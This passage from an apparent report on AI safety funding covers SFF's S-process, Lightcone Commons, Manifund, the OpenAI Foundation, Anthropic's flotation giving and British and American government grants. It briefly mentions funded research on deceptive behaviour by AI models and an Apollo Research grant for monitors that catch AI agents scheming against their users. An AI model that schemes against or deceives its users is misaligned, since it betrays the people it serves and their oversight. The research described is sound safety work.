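One of the 2026 recommenders had already published a long complaint, *SFF is very suboptimal*. SFF had told recommenders to expect 30 hours of work, but the required tasks took much longer. The applications were so long that the writer could not recall reading a single one in full and often relied on AI summaries. Some recommenders also drew curves that did not match their opinions. One experienced recommender's first curves implied that no applicant could do any good with more than $1.7m.

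Ashkie replied that recommenders had to skim about 200 proposals, up from about 120 the year before, but form opinions on only 50. He also argued that a shorter application form would attract more careless submissions. Another recommender agreed with the complaint, but an applicant who was used to US government research grants found SFF's form easy by comparison. The complaint still called the funding decisions moderately good, with a guess that they achieved more than half of what a better system could with the same budget.

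Permanent staff would have been less likely to publish such a complaint, since they share a reputation and depend on the same employer. But they would have known more about the applicants. SFF has nobody who follows an organisation from year to year, and most of its recommenders are new to the work.

### Speculation grants

SFF's main round takes about five months from the application deadline to a decision, which is too long for a founder who needs income sooner. SFF therefore gives about 40 people, called Speculators, budgets for faster grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program* (2025) reports a typical budget of $400,000 and an average of around $500,000, for a combined total of about $20m. A single Speculator can approve a grant within a week of the request, and most recipients receive the money within a month of approval.

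SFF later deducts the grant from its main-round recommendation, but if the recommendation is smaller than the grant, the recipient can keep the excess. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety had already received about $434,000 when SFF recommended $289,000 for it in the main round.

Each Speculator's budget depends on how the recommenders later rate that Speculator's grants. In SFF's own example, Alice starts with $200,000 and makes a $50,000 grant. The recommenders later value it at $33,000, on a scale where the most valuable dollar in the round counts as a full dollar. If Tallinn has chosen to pay back three times the assessed value, Alice gets $99,000 and now has $249,000, which she can only give away.

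This gives Speculators a reason to choose carefully, but it rewards them for predicting what the recommenders will think a few months later, not for what the project eventually achieves. A Speculator who backs an idea that the recommenders dislike will have less to spend next time. The scheme may therefore favour unusual ideas that somebody on the panel already likes over those that nobody there has considered.

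Speculation grants are also the usual way into the main round. Only applicants who receive one are guaranteed consideration, and more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one. Some of these grants probably served mainly to get the applicant into the main round. The Future Society, a policy group, received a $10,000 speculation grant in 2025 before SFF recommended it for $336,000.

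### Lightcone Commons

In July 2026, Oliver Habryka, who helped design speculation grants, launched a rival called Lightcone Commons. It also uses the S-process, but it lets any number of donors join or leave and is meant to run more often. Donors can state their own preferences, follow evaluators, or combine the two. When several donors want to fund the same project, Lightcone Commons splits the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away, which reduces the temptation to free ride. For example, donors with $9m and $1m to give would pay $90,000 and $10,000 towards a $100,000 project.

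The platform charges a 3% fee and evaluators receive another 2% of the money they direct, so a $1m grant costs the donor $1.05m. Large donors pay less. These fees pay for software and evaluators' time, but evaluators also earn more when donors follow their advice.

The first round was expected to total $15m to $25m but grew to about $45m. Tallinn had offered $10m if other donors contributed the same amount. Applications closed on 23 August, and evaluators were due to finish two months later. By 1 November Lightcone Commons had published neither a list of grants nor a final total, though the prediction-market company Manifold Markets had announced that it would receive $275,000. Habryka hopes to hold a round every month and cut the average decision time to two or three weeks.

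### Regranting at Manifund and an open call for small projects

Regranting is simpler than the S-process. A donor gives a regrantor a budget, and the regrantor alone decides how to grant it. On Manifund, applicants post public proposals, and regrantors and other donors choose which to support. Applicants can receive money within days. The platform has about two full-time staff and distributed $7.05m to roughly 167 projects in the first ten months of 2026, an average of $42,000 per project.

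One of its regrantors, Marcus Abramovitch, runs the $500,000 Falcon Fund, which aims to decide within about a week and mostly makes grants of $25,000 to $150,000. A regrantor who knows a field well can act on a hunch that would take weeks to explain to a committee. But one person's mistake is enough to produce a bad grant, and the main safeguard is that proposals and decisions are public.

Manifund's money comes from fewer people than the number of regrantors suggests. JueYan Zhang, a former BlackRock portfolio manager, runs the pooled AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund almost alone. In the same ten months, the fund gave $2.77m through its Manifund account, equivalent to 39% of the platform's total.

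Demand for small grants far exceeds supply. In 2026 grantmaking.ai, a project housed at Manifund, ran an open call with $1m from the donor Anton Makiievskyi. It received 581 applications and funded 33, or fewer than 6%, at an average of about $30,000. Reviewers endorsed 91 projects, so at least 58 endorsed projects went unfunded. For these projects, the problem was a lack of funds rather than evaluators. By November, grantmaking.ai had not announced a second round.

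### From the Long-Term Future Fund to the Transformative AI Fund

Founders used to get many of these small first grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, which took open applications and had part-time managers. EA Funds, the grantmaking arm of the Centre for Effective Altruism, says the fund has made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35m. The fund gave $5m to $6m a year until 2024, but only $1.2m in 2025. It closed in August 2026.

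The outgoing managers blamed the closure partly on institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and work close to policy. EA Funds said the fund's identity was too closely tied to the people who ran it for a new team to take it over unchanged. The fund still had about $3.7m. Around $2.8m was for existing applicants, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and the other $0.9m was seed funding for a successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

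The new fund has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, and makes early-stage grants, typically below $150,000. EA Funds argues that more people would try to start organisations if they could count on a quick first cheque, and that some pilots would not happen without $25,000. In contrast to Coefficient's active grantmaking, Lundin's fund will take ideas from anyone at any time, and it expects most of its grants to achieve little. It plans to report every quarter on what it funds and why. By November, none of its grants had appeared in its public database, and it was warning applicants on its application form of delays beyond the stated six to eight weeks.

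### What more evaluators can and cannot fix

For a founder who needs a first grant, the main gain is speed.

| Source of money | Who decides | Size of grants | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFF main round | Recommenders and funders | $549,000 on average in 2026 | About five months |
| SFF speculation grant | One Speculator | $10,000 to $520,000 in 2025 | From one week |
| Lightcone Commons | Evaluators and funders | Not yet published | About two months in the first round |
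| Manifund | One regrantor or donor | Up to $500,000 | Days |
| Transformative AI Fund | Full-time staff | Usually below $150,000 | Six to eight weeks or more |

Individuals with their own budgets decide most quickly. The S-process is slower but better at moving large sums to projects that a committee would reject. Both give founders a second chance if Coefficient turns them down.

They do less to spread the financial risk. Moskovitz and Tallinn paid for the whole of SFF's 2026 main round and also contribute to Lightcone Commons. If Moskovitz's fortune shrank, both systems would lose funding at the same time as Coefficient.

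Many of the same people also hold several of these roles. Mowshowitz and Nate Soares, for example, were SFF recommenders in 2025, are on its list of Speculators and evaluate for Lightcone Commons. Lundin also evaluates for Lightcone Commons. An applicant who fails to persuade this group therefore has fewer independent chances than there are funds.

The field is small, so evaluators often know the applicants or work for them. Soares and Malo Bourgon lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, and were two of the six Main Track recommenders in 2025. SFF recommended $1.607m for MIRI that year, but only $46,000 of that came from the Main Track. In an earlier round, recommenders could not fund organisations if they had declared a tie to them, and a similar rule could explain the low figure. Such a rule stops recommenders from voting money to their own employer,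 but the other recommenders who judge that employer still work closely with them. If SFF published the recommenders' curves and ties, outsiders could check whether this affects the results.

Adding evaluators can also easily increase the time people spend applying, because every extra fund with its own form means more work. If each application to grantmaking.ai took only two hours, the 548 unsuccessful applicants together spent almost 1,100 hours, or more than six months of full-time work. Lightcone Commons sensibly reduces this work by importing applications from Manifund, grantmaking.ai and the Long-Term Future Fund, so that people do not have to start again.

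None of these systems is well suited to funding regular work over several years. SFF's recommenders change, their budgets are fixed only at the end of the round, and each round starts afresh. *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* points out that a conventional foundation can make more flexible pledges, fund sensitive work in private and attach conditions to its money. Coefficient could promise Epoch $68m over three years, whereas SFF's 2025 recommendation for METR was $548,000, of which $428,000 depended on matching donations. An incident exchange could use a speculation grant to build a prototype and SFF's main round to hire its first analysts, but it would have to persuade a new panel every year to keep them.

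## Money from AI companies and their shareholders

The donors behind Coefficient Giving and SFF made their fortunes at Facebook and Skype. AI companies, their founders and their staff could soon give far more. Headline figures often combine four kinds of money that work differently.

| Kind of money | Example | Who chooses the recipients | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company grant | The AI Safety Fund | The company, or an administrator it appoints | The company can stop at any time |
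| Foundation grant backed by company shares | The OpenAI Foundation | The foundation | The budget depends on the share price |
| Gift from an employee or founder | Pledges by Anthropic's staff | The individual | It may go to any cause, or wait for years |
| Free computing | Nvidia's offer to British researchers | Usually the company | It cannot pay salaries |

### The AI Safety Fund

The founding members of the Frontier Model Forum (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) set up the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 to pay for research outside their own companies. Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation also contributed. The total was "$10 million+" according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund* and $12m according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), which does not break the sum down by donor.

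The Meridian Institute ran the fund independently of the companies, which limited the companies' influence over who would study their products. In the first round, which began in April 2024, 12 recipients shared $4m for work on biological safety tests, dangerous capabilities and deceptive behaviour by AI models.

Some of this money paid for tools that every developer can use. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, built a test of 322 questions, many with photographs or microscope images, to measure how well a model can help someone troubleshoot virus experiments. Companies, regulators and academics can obtain it. Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote roughly 1,000 prompts to check whether models would help with bacterial weapons.

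The second round was slower. The fund asked for proposals in late 2024 and stopped accepting them in January 2025. In June Meridian announced it was closing, and the Forum took over the fund. The fund awarded just over $5.2m in November, about ten months after the deadline. SFF's main round takes half as long. The change of administrator probably contributed to the wait.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names 11 recipients, chosen from more than 100 proposals. One grant went to Apollo Research to build monitors that catch AI agents scheming against their users, and another went to Morgan State University to compare how people do cybersecurity work with and without AI tools. The average grant was about $470,000. A grant of that size pays for a project, but an organisation would need other money to keep its staff afterwards.

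Meridian's closure also removed the separation between the donors and the grants. Six executives sit on the Forum's board, one each from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. There is no sign that any of them steered the second round, but evaluators such as Apollo were now receiving money from an association whose members they might have to criticise.

The two rounds total $9.2m, so at most $2.8m of the $12m can be left, before running costs. On an earlier version of the *AI Safety Fund* page, the Forum invited researchers to register for future rounds, but it now offers only to spend the "remaining funds" on narrow, urgent projects. Manifund found no new grantees in the first ten months of 2026 and concluded that the fund appears to be winding down.

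Lack of money does not explain this. Anthropic alone gave $40m in 2026 to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. That is more than three times what all the donors together put into the fund. The companies also stayed interested in the Forum itself, an industry-supported body whose revenue rose from $2m to $3m between its 2024 and 2025 financial years. Members of the Forum get a place in its discussions and a private channel for sharing threats, whereas a donor to the fund gets research that its rivals can read too.

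Free riding may also have played a part. Amazon and Meta joined the Forum in May 2024, after the first grants, and neither appears on the fund's list of supporters, perhaps because nobody asked them. The founding members may also prefer other routes, as when OpenAI put £5.6m into a fund run by the British government. Whatever the reason, nobody had promised grantees a third round or was obliged to provide one. Under Koivula and Tlaie's plan for a common fund to pay evaluators, a single large developer would contribute at least $10m, almost as much as the AI Safety Fund raised from all its supporters.

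### The OpenAI Foundation

When OpenAI restructured in 2025, the original nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company and owns a large stake in it. At the end of 2025, the foundation held $140.2bn in shares and $26.8bn in rights to more, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) summarises a New York Times report that this makes the foundation the largest charity in the United States.

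In 2025 the foundation gave away about $41m, or one dollar for every $4,000 it held. In June 2026 it planned to invest more than $1bn over the following year, measured by agreements approved rather than cash paid. By late September it had paid out nearly $200m. A Chinese news report from 4 December, TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元* (2026), puts approvals over the previous eight months at $1bn and payments at several hundred million dollars. $1bn is 0.6% of the foundation's assets, though shares in a private company are hard to sell in bulk.

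The OpenAI Foundation has three main programmes: life sciences, civil society and AI resilience. The AI resilience programme, run by OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, covers biological and cyber defence, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. In June the foundation promised to publish its AI resilience grants, worth at least $130m, "soon". By 1 November it had not done so, and it offered no way to apply for AI safety money. The totals reported in December cover every programme, so readers cannot tell from them how much has reached AI safety groups.

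The other two programmes are more open. In October the foundation named 163 community groups that would share $50m (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). The groups had applied for the money and may spend it freely. In September *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125m for scientific datasets and named some of the recipients. The foundation has disclosed none of its AI resilience grants, perhaps simply because the contracts are unfinished. Some of these grants may be harder to publicise because they could involve work on biological or cyber attacks, but that would not explain why it has disclosed none.

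The foundation is also short of staff. In August it described its AI resilience team as "still small", and by November only three members were publicly known. It has been hiring from other funders, including Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient Giving and, in July, Michael Belinsky, who led Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme. By November Schmidt had not named a successor or announced any awards from its three AI safety calls of 2026. Belinsky's departure may not have caused the delay, but a new funder that recruits experienced grantmakers from existing ones adds less to the field's capacity than its budget suggests.

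In September Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, joined the foundation's board, which should help it judge technical proposals. His appointment cannot remove the foundation's conflict of interest, because nearly all its wealth is a stake in OpenAI. An evaluator that took the foundation's money and then published a damaging report on OpenAI's models could reduce its funder's wealth. Some evaluators restrict what they accept from such donors.

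### What Anthropic's flotation released

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at $83 each. The sale gave the holdings of its founders and roughly 5,300 employees a daily market price, and much of that wealth is meant for charity. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes the main channels for these donations. The table shows each channel's value at the offer price and at about $120, the 4 December share price implied by Fortune's reporting.

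| Channel | Value at $83 | Value at $120 | When money can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70bn | $102bn | No timetable |
| Shares pledged by employees | $20bn | $29bn | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| The company's match of those pledges | $46bn | $67bn | Depends on employees' gifts |
| Co-founders' promise | $112bn | $162bn | Partly from about May 2027, fully by November 2027 |

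The Public Benefit Fund received 846.8m shares, or 5% of the company. Anthropic wholly owns the fund, so it falls between a company grant and an independent foundation. The board may add another 2% of the company each time its value rises 50% above a baseline, which is reportedly the offer price. The first rise would come at a share price of $124.50, slightly above the price in early December, and would allow the board to add shares worth about $42bn. No similar rule tops up the fund when the price falls. Anthropic has promised more details of how it will govern the fund.

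About half of Anthropic's employees take part in the donation scheme. The company adds three shares for every share that a longer-serving employee pledges, and one for every share from a newer employee. A longer-serving employee who pledges 10,000 shares therefore directs 40,000 shares, worth $3.3m at the offer price, to charity.

Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares. In October, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) based its estimate on the last private share price. At the offer price a month later, the pledged shares were worth $112bn. Anthropic told investors that the founders' pledges are "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not decided when to give, how much at a time, or to whom.

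### Why the money is slow to arrive

A lock-up stops insiders from selling their shares for a time after a company goes public. Most of Anthropic's shareholders face a lock-up of up to 180 days. It would end in mid-May 2027, or sooner if the company's first-quarter results trigger an early release. Many employees also cannot give away most of their shares before then. The co-founders may have to wait up to a year, although some of their shares could be released after about six months.

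Donor-advised funds can add a much longer delay. A donor gives money or shares to an account at a sponsoring charity, usually gets the tax deduction at once, and later recommends which groups should receive grants. The law doesn't require the account to pay out a minimum each year, so billions of dollars could count as given before any working charity has received them.

Adam Nash, who runs Daffy, a donor-advised fund provider that works with Anthropic, expects AI workers to be quicker to give because they see the technology's effects every day, though he has an interest in saying so. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, says few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", but he also expects AI donors to feel more urgency than earlier ones (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*).

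Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving has projected that AI wealth will add about $40bn a year to American giving. He based this on a May 2026 estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the flotations of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370bn in charitable assets. If the owners gave away 10% of that each year, they would give $37bn, which Berger rounded up and compared to "four or five Gates Foundations" in Smith's interview.

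The estimate of assets no longer looks high. At $120 a share, Anthropic's four channels come to about $360bn, and the OpenAI Foundation had another $167bn at the end of 2025. The 10% rate is much more doubtful. The OpenAI Foundation would have to give away almost $17bn a year to meet it, many times what it has given so far. Founders who can revoke their pledges don't have to give at any set rate.

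Not all the money will go to AI safety. AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) notes that many of Anthropic's founders and staff have ties to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most cost-effective ways of doing good and favours both AI safety and global health. The movement also supports farm animal welfare. In July, *AI workers just got together and donated $40 million* (Fore, 2026) described gifts to improve the lives of chickens, pigs and other farmed animals after a popular technology podcast took up the subject.

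Anthropic's company grants have also gone elsewhere so far. It has committed $200m to work on AI's effects on jobs, $150m to a fellowship that places people at nonprofits to help them use AI, and $50m to a fund for charities in the San Francisco Bay Area, whose first recipients included a food bank and a homeless shelter.

Still, if 5% of $37bn a year went to AI safety, that would be $1.85bn, as much as Manifund expects all the field's funders to give in 2026. To get any of it, the founders of a new incident exchange would first have to find the donors, who are a few thousand employees with separate accounts and no common application form. Many of them will probably follow the advice of Coefficient or a similar adviser.

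### Free computing

In October 2026, Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, promised computing "valued at $250 million" to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Spread evenly over the planned five years, that is $50 million a year, about five times what Schmidt Sciences gave to AI safety in 2025.

Computing is a large expense for groups that train or test big models, so donated computing could free up cash. But it usually costs the giver less than its list price, and a group that already has enough chips gains little from more. An incident exchange, for example, mostly needs analysts and lawyers. A developer that gives evaluators free use of its own models can also withdraw that access after an unwelcome report.

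Some funders offer services as well as cash. Mercor, a company that supplies human experts to AI developers, announced a $5m safety fund in September 2026 that can cover researchers' time, the cost of using AI models, and hours from Mercor's experts. The fund is open to universities, nonprofits and small companies in the United States and Britain, but not to start-ups that, like Mercor, sell AI training data.

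### When AI shares fall

Correlation risk is the danger that several sources of income fail together because they depend on the same thing, which for AI safety groups is increasingly the price of AI shares.

Suppose a charity that tests AI models spends $10m a year. Its only donor has set aside $100m for giving, with $90m in AI shares and $10m in cash. The donor gives away a tenth of the total each year. If AI shares fall by 80%, the $90m shrinks to $18m. The donor then has $28m left and gives $2.8m, so the charity loses 72% of its income. The table compares this charity with two that have more donors.

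| Who funds the charity | Income before the fall | Income after it |
|---|---|---|
| One donor with 90% of the money in AI shares | $10m | $2.8m |
| Five such donors, each giving $2m | $10m | $2.8m |
| Two such donors and three with no AI shares, each giving $2m | $10m | $7.1m |

Going from one donor to five does not help if they own the same shares. Even the last row is optimistic, since a crash in AI would probably reduce the value of other investments too. A fall of this size is possible, since the Nasdaq index of mostly American technology shares lost nearly 80% between 2000 and 2002. Every charity in the same position would be asking the remaining donors for help at the same time.

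Effective altruists lost a major backer in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange collapsed. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that the movement has learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. Having several funders offers less protection if many of them made their money at the same company.

Some donors outside the AI companies have this exposure too. Moskovitz, Coefficient's main donor, was an early investor in Anthropic. A spokesperson said that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. The couple have not said which nonprofit. If it has kept the shares and plans to spend them on AI safety, the size of its grants will depend on the value of Anthropic's shares.

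Stan overstates the case, for now, in calling independent scrutiny of advanced AI "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", meaning that its budget rises and falls with the value of the companies it examines. Coefficient has promised its largest grantees fixed dollar sums for two or more years, and most of the Anthropic money has not yet reached anyone. The description will become more accurate if the new donors keep their shares and groups grow to match the donors' pledges.

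Some of this risk may cancel out. If AI shares crashed because progress had stalled, safety work would also matter less. In that case, funding would rise and fall with the pace of AI progress, which is roughly what a donor worried about advanced AI should want.

Share prices can fall while the technology keeps improving. Price wars, high interest rates or too many data centres could all wipe out profits without making any model safer. The internet kept growing after the dot-com crash of 2000. A serious accident could push shares down when evaluators and incident analysts had the most work to do, and companies short of cash might also cut their own safety teams. A developer can also lose value because a competitor has overtaken it. If OpenAI pulled far ahead of Anthropic, gifts from Anthropic's staff would shrink even though AI would be no less dangerous.

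### Reserves or early spending

A charity can protect itself by saving. With $10m in reserve, the charity in the example could keep spending at its old rate for about 17 months after the crash. If it cut its budget to $6m, the reserve would last about three years, perhaps long enough to find other donors. But the $10m would otherwise have paid for a full year of work, and if Coefficient's staff are right about how soon powerful AI may arrive, money saved for 2030 could be spent too late to do much good.

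Donors can ease this conflict by selling shares early and paying several years' grants in advance. The charity then knows what it can spend, even if the shares later crash. The donor gives up any later gains, which can be large. A donor who sold at Anthropic's offer price would have missed a rise of about 45% by early December. A donor-advised fund can help if it sells the shares and holds cash, but the charity still has to wait for the grant.

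Most of Anthropic's employees cannot sell their shares before the spring. A charity that hires staff before then on the basis of these employees' pledges is betting on what the shares will be worth when the lock-up ends.

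## The Alignment Project and government grants

Governments depend much less on AI share prices than the field's main donors do, and they have a reason to pay for work that mostly benefits the public. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the British government, tests advanced AI models and has run several grant schemes. The largest, the Alignment Project, is a pooled fund for alignment research.

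### A pooled fund with a government host

AISI launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with more than £15m. By February 2026, new backers had raised the total to more than £27m (about $36m).

| Kind of backer | At the launch | Joined by February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Governments and research bodies | AISI, UK Research and Innovation, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Canada's AI Safety Institute, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research | Australia's AI Safety Institute |
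| Companies | Amazon Web Services, Anthropic | OpenAI, Microsoft |
| Philanthropies and investors | Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, the Safe AI Fund | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures, Renaissance Philanthropy |

OpenAI gave £5.6m ($7.5m), about a fifth of the £27m total. Amazon offered up to £5m in cloud computing, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. If the total includes the full £5m, the two companies supplied almost two-fifths of it. Manifund found no breakdown by funder, so outsiders cannot tell how much taxpayers paid.

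OpenAI joined after AISI's reviewers had assessed the proposals. It said in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money would pay for more of the projects already vetted and would not influence how AISI chose them. Renaissance Philanthropy helps to administer the grant. This arrangement puts more distance between OpenAI and the researchers than a direct grant would, but the separation is incomplete because the rules in UK AISI's *How to apply* let each funder score applications by its own criteria.

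### From 800 applications to 60 grants

Applicants first sent an expression of interest, which AISI judged on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the team's ability to deliver. Those who passed had four weeks to improve their plans and budgets with help from an AISI "research sponsor". A separate panel then assessed the full proposals. The numbers come from UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

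| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Expressions of interest | More than 800 | |
| Full proposals | 101 | About 13% |
| Grants | 60 | 59% |

At most 7.5% of applicants got a grant, a slightly higher rate than in grantmaking.ai's open call for much smaller grants. AISI turned down about seven in eight applicants before the full proposal stage, which saved them weeks of work. Most applicants who wrote a full proposal got a grant.

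Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1m. If the 60 projects shared £27m, the average grant was £450,000, some of it possibly in computing instead of cash. Applications came from 42 countries and the funded projects from eight. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris received a grant to study which rules and incentives would keep AI systems safe and useful. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict.

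Another grant went to LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded. LawZero is building an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, which creates a conflict of interest even if he had no say in the decision. AISI's published selection rules kept research sponsors off the final panel but did not cover advisers' ties.

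AISI planned to decide on grants in November 2025, about two months after the application deadline. It announced them in February 2026, five months after the deadline, though some applicants may have heard earlier. SFF's main round takes about as long.

### The second round

The second round did not open as planned. In February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised it for the summer. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said the institute was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants.

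AISI did not explain the change on that page, but the reason may be that it lost the people who ran the fund. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, left to start Resolution, the alignment group that Coefficient Giving funds. Two members of AISI's alignment team joined him as founders, and Resolution said more researchers from the team would follow. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving gave family reasons for leaving and called AISI his favourite job to date, so there is no sign that he left out of frustration with government.

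Resolution's $160m grant is more than four times the size of the whole Alignment Project. Alignment research may well gain from the move, but the other researchers AISI funded have lost a likely source of further funding. Projects last one year by default, so many of the first grants will probably run out in late 2026 or early 2027.

### What a government host adds

Few private foundations could have persuaded three governments and four competing technology companies to put money into one fund. A public body is a more neutral host than any of the companies, and officials take its choices more seriously. OpenAI also liked that AISI already had a selection process and a large pool of reviewed proposals, because OpenAI could then add money without hiring grantmakers, who are scarce.

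AISI has recruited more than 100 technical staff, and some of them can advise grantees throughout their projects. Most foundations have nobody to spare for this. AISI also gets priority access to leading models. This access may become more valuable, because Resolution expects developers to withhold their strongest models from outside groups that lack good security. Grantees do not automatically share AISI's access, though the Alignment Project can give them credits for using commercial models.

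Research inside government can also reach decision makers quickly. Irving recalls that within days of arriving he was helping to get the technical wording right in the Seoul Commitments, a set of safety promises that AI companies made in 2024. He wrote this while recruiting for AISI, but the example is specific enough to be persuasive.

A government funder may also have classified information, such as how a hostile state attacks computer networks, that it can use to choose which problems to fund. Researchers without security clearance have to trust its choices. Classified information is more helpful for research on cyber attacks or biological weapons than for the mathematics of alignment, where most of the relevant work is public.

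### What it restricts

The Alignment Project pays monthly in arrears, after grantees report on their progress. A new nonprofit that won an average grant of £450,000 for one year and spent it evenly would need £37,500 for the first month before it could claim anything. If AISI took another month to check the claim and pay, the nonprofit would need £75,000 in total. A university can cover that easily, but a new organisation might have to ask another donor for a bridging grant. AISI allowed one payment in advance only in exceptional cases.

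The money can pay for salaries and running costs, but only for the agreed project, which usually lasts six months to two years, so it is not general support. Winners had one week to sign AISI's standard agreement and could not negotiate it. Founders without a legal entity faced conflicting guidance. AISI invited "independent" teams to apply, while the official notice in the UK government's *The Alignment Project* defined eligible nonprofits as registered organisations.

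These rules protect taxpayers from paying for work that never happens. They also make it hard to use public grants to build an organisation, which has to hire people before it has results to report and keep them when a project ends. Annual budgets make this harder, because a British department cannot freely carry unspent money into the next financial year or promise money it has not yet received.

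Political priorities can change even faster. In February 2025 the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) and shifted its emphasis towards crime and national security. Four months later its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both institutes kept testing models, but a nonprofit that had planned around the old priorities would have had to adapt.

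Some of this friction is avoidable. Irving thinks AISI won more freedom within government as it produced results. Governments can also pay for work in other ways. The European Union's AI Office has a contract with METR, and Germany has an agency that pays for open-source software.

### Other routes to public support

AISI's smaller Challenge Fund offers £50,000 to £200,000 to universities and nonprofits in any country. UK AISI's *Grants* sets out similar terms, including payment in arrears. The table compares the Alignment Project with four larger programmes. Nvidia's programme is private but supports research at British universities.

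| Programme | Amount | Who can apply | Can it fund a new nonprofit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | £50,000 to £1m per project | Universities, companies, nonprofits and independent teams worldwide | Yes, for a research project, but it is closed |
| AI Forge | $750,000 to $3m for up to a year | Research teams led by American universities | Probably only as a university's partner |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | £59m for the whole programme | Universities, companies, nonprofits and individuals | Yes, if its work fits the programme |
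| NSF Tech Labs | $10m to $50m a year for at least four years | Independent research teams | Yes, this is one of its purposes |
| Nvidia's pledge | Computing worth about $50m a year | British academic groups, so far | Not with cash |

#### AI Forge

DARPA, which funds research for the US military, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds civilian science, announced AI Forge in June 2026. They work with CAISI. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) argues that companies neglect many AI problems that matter for national security because the solutions have no immediate commercial use. This is close to the usual argument for funding public goods.

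The research agenda came out of a workshop with eight leading AI companies and officials from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. DARPA (2026) plans to update it every six months. The agenda includes research on how models work internally, how to keep control of them and how to make them harder to attack. The award sizes and lengths shown above come from Granted AI, a company that helps researchers find grants.

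A nonprofit will administer the programme, but universities will lead the research. In their request for information, the agencies asked only about the interests of American universities. The budget will also cover aims other than safety. NSF expects AI Forge to advance AI "capabilities for the benefit of U.S. national security", so some of the money may make AI more powerful without making it safer.

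#### ARIA

ARIA is a British agency that funds high-risk research. It has more freedom than most public bodies because Parliament exempted it from normal procurement rules. Its programme directors choose a technical goal and then look for teams to pursue it. Its Safeguarded AI programme funds research on mathematical ways to guarantee that an AI system will behave safely. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists experts in formal verification, which means proving that a system meets its specification, and people who study how such systems would fit into society.

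A new nonprofit can apply to ARIA on its own, but its work has to serve the programme director's plan. ARIA is therefore a good funder for a team whose technical idea fits that plan, but a poor one for a group that wants to run a shared service.

#### Tech Labs

NSF's Tech Labs initiative comes closest to public seed funding for a large organisation. NSF announced the initiative in late 2025 as a way to launch and expand independent research organisations that tackle problems universities and companies cannot easily solve. It resembles a proposal by Caleb Watney of the Institute for Progress, a think tank. The American Institute of Physics reports that Watney proposed giving 25 laboratories $10m to $50m a year each for seven years, which would cost between $1.75bn and $8.75bn in total.

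*NSF Tech Labs Will Fund Research Teams Up to $50 Million* (Almeida, 2026) describes flexible contracts that tie payment to milestones instead of publications. The smallest award would be $40m over four years. That term is longer than Coefficient's recent commitments to Epoch and Redwood, and it would give a new laboratory time to hire senior people.

NSF has since opened a programme called X-Labs, apparently a development of the same idea. Teams can get up to $1.5m in the first phase and up to $50m a year in the next. One of its competitions, on quantum systems, closed in July 2026. An AI safety group would need NSF to choose a suitable topic, and an incident exchange would struggle to qualify even then because most of its work is not research.

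#### Nvidia's pledge

Nvidia's pledge could matter more to British universities than to new organisations. According to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026), British cloud companies will supply the computing, but by mid-October Nvidia had not settled which companies or on what terms. The planned research involves Imperial College and two groups, BOLD and SOFAIR, led by Oxford University and University College London.

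Nvidia also plans to invest in five British start-ups, in fields including drug discovery, quantum computing and the risk of infrastructure failure. None appears to work mainly on AI safety. A new nonprofit that wanted computing power from Nvidia would probably have to work with one of the universities.

### Does a public grant bring in more money?

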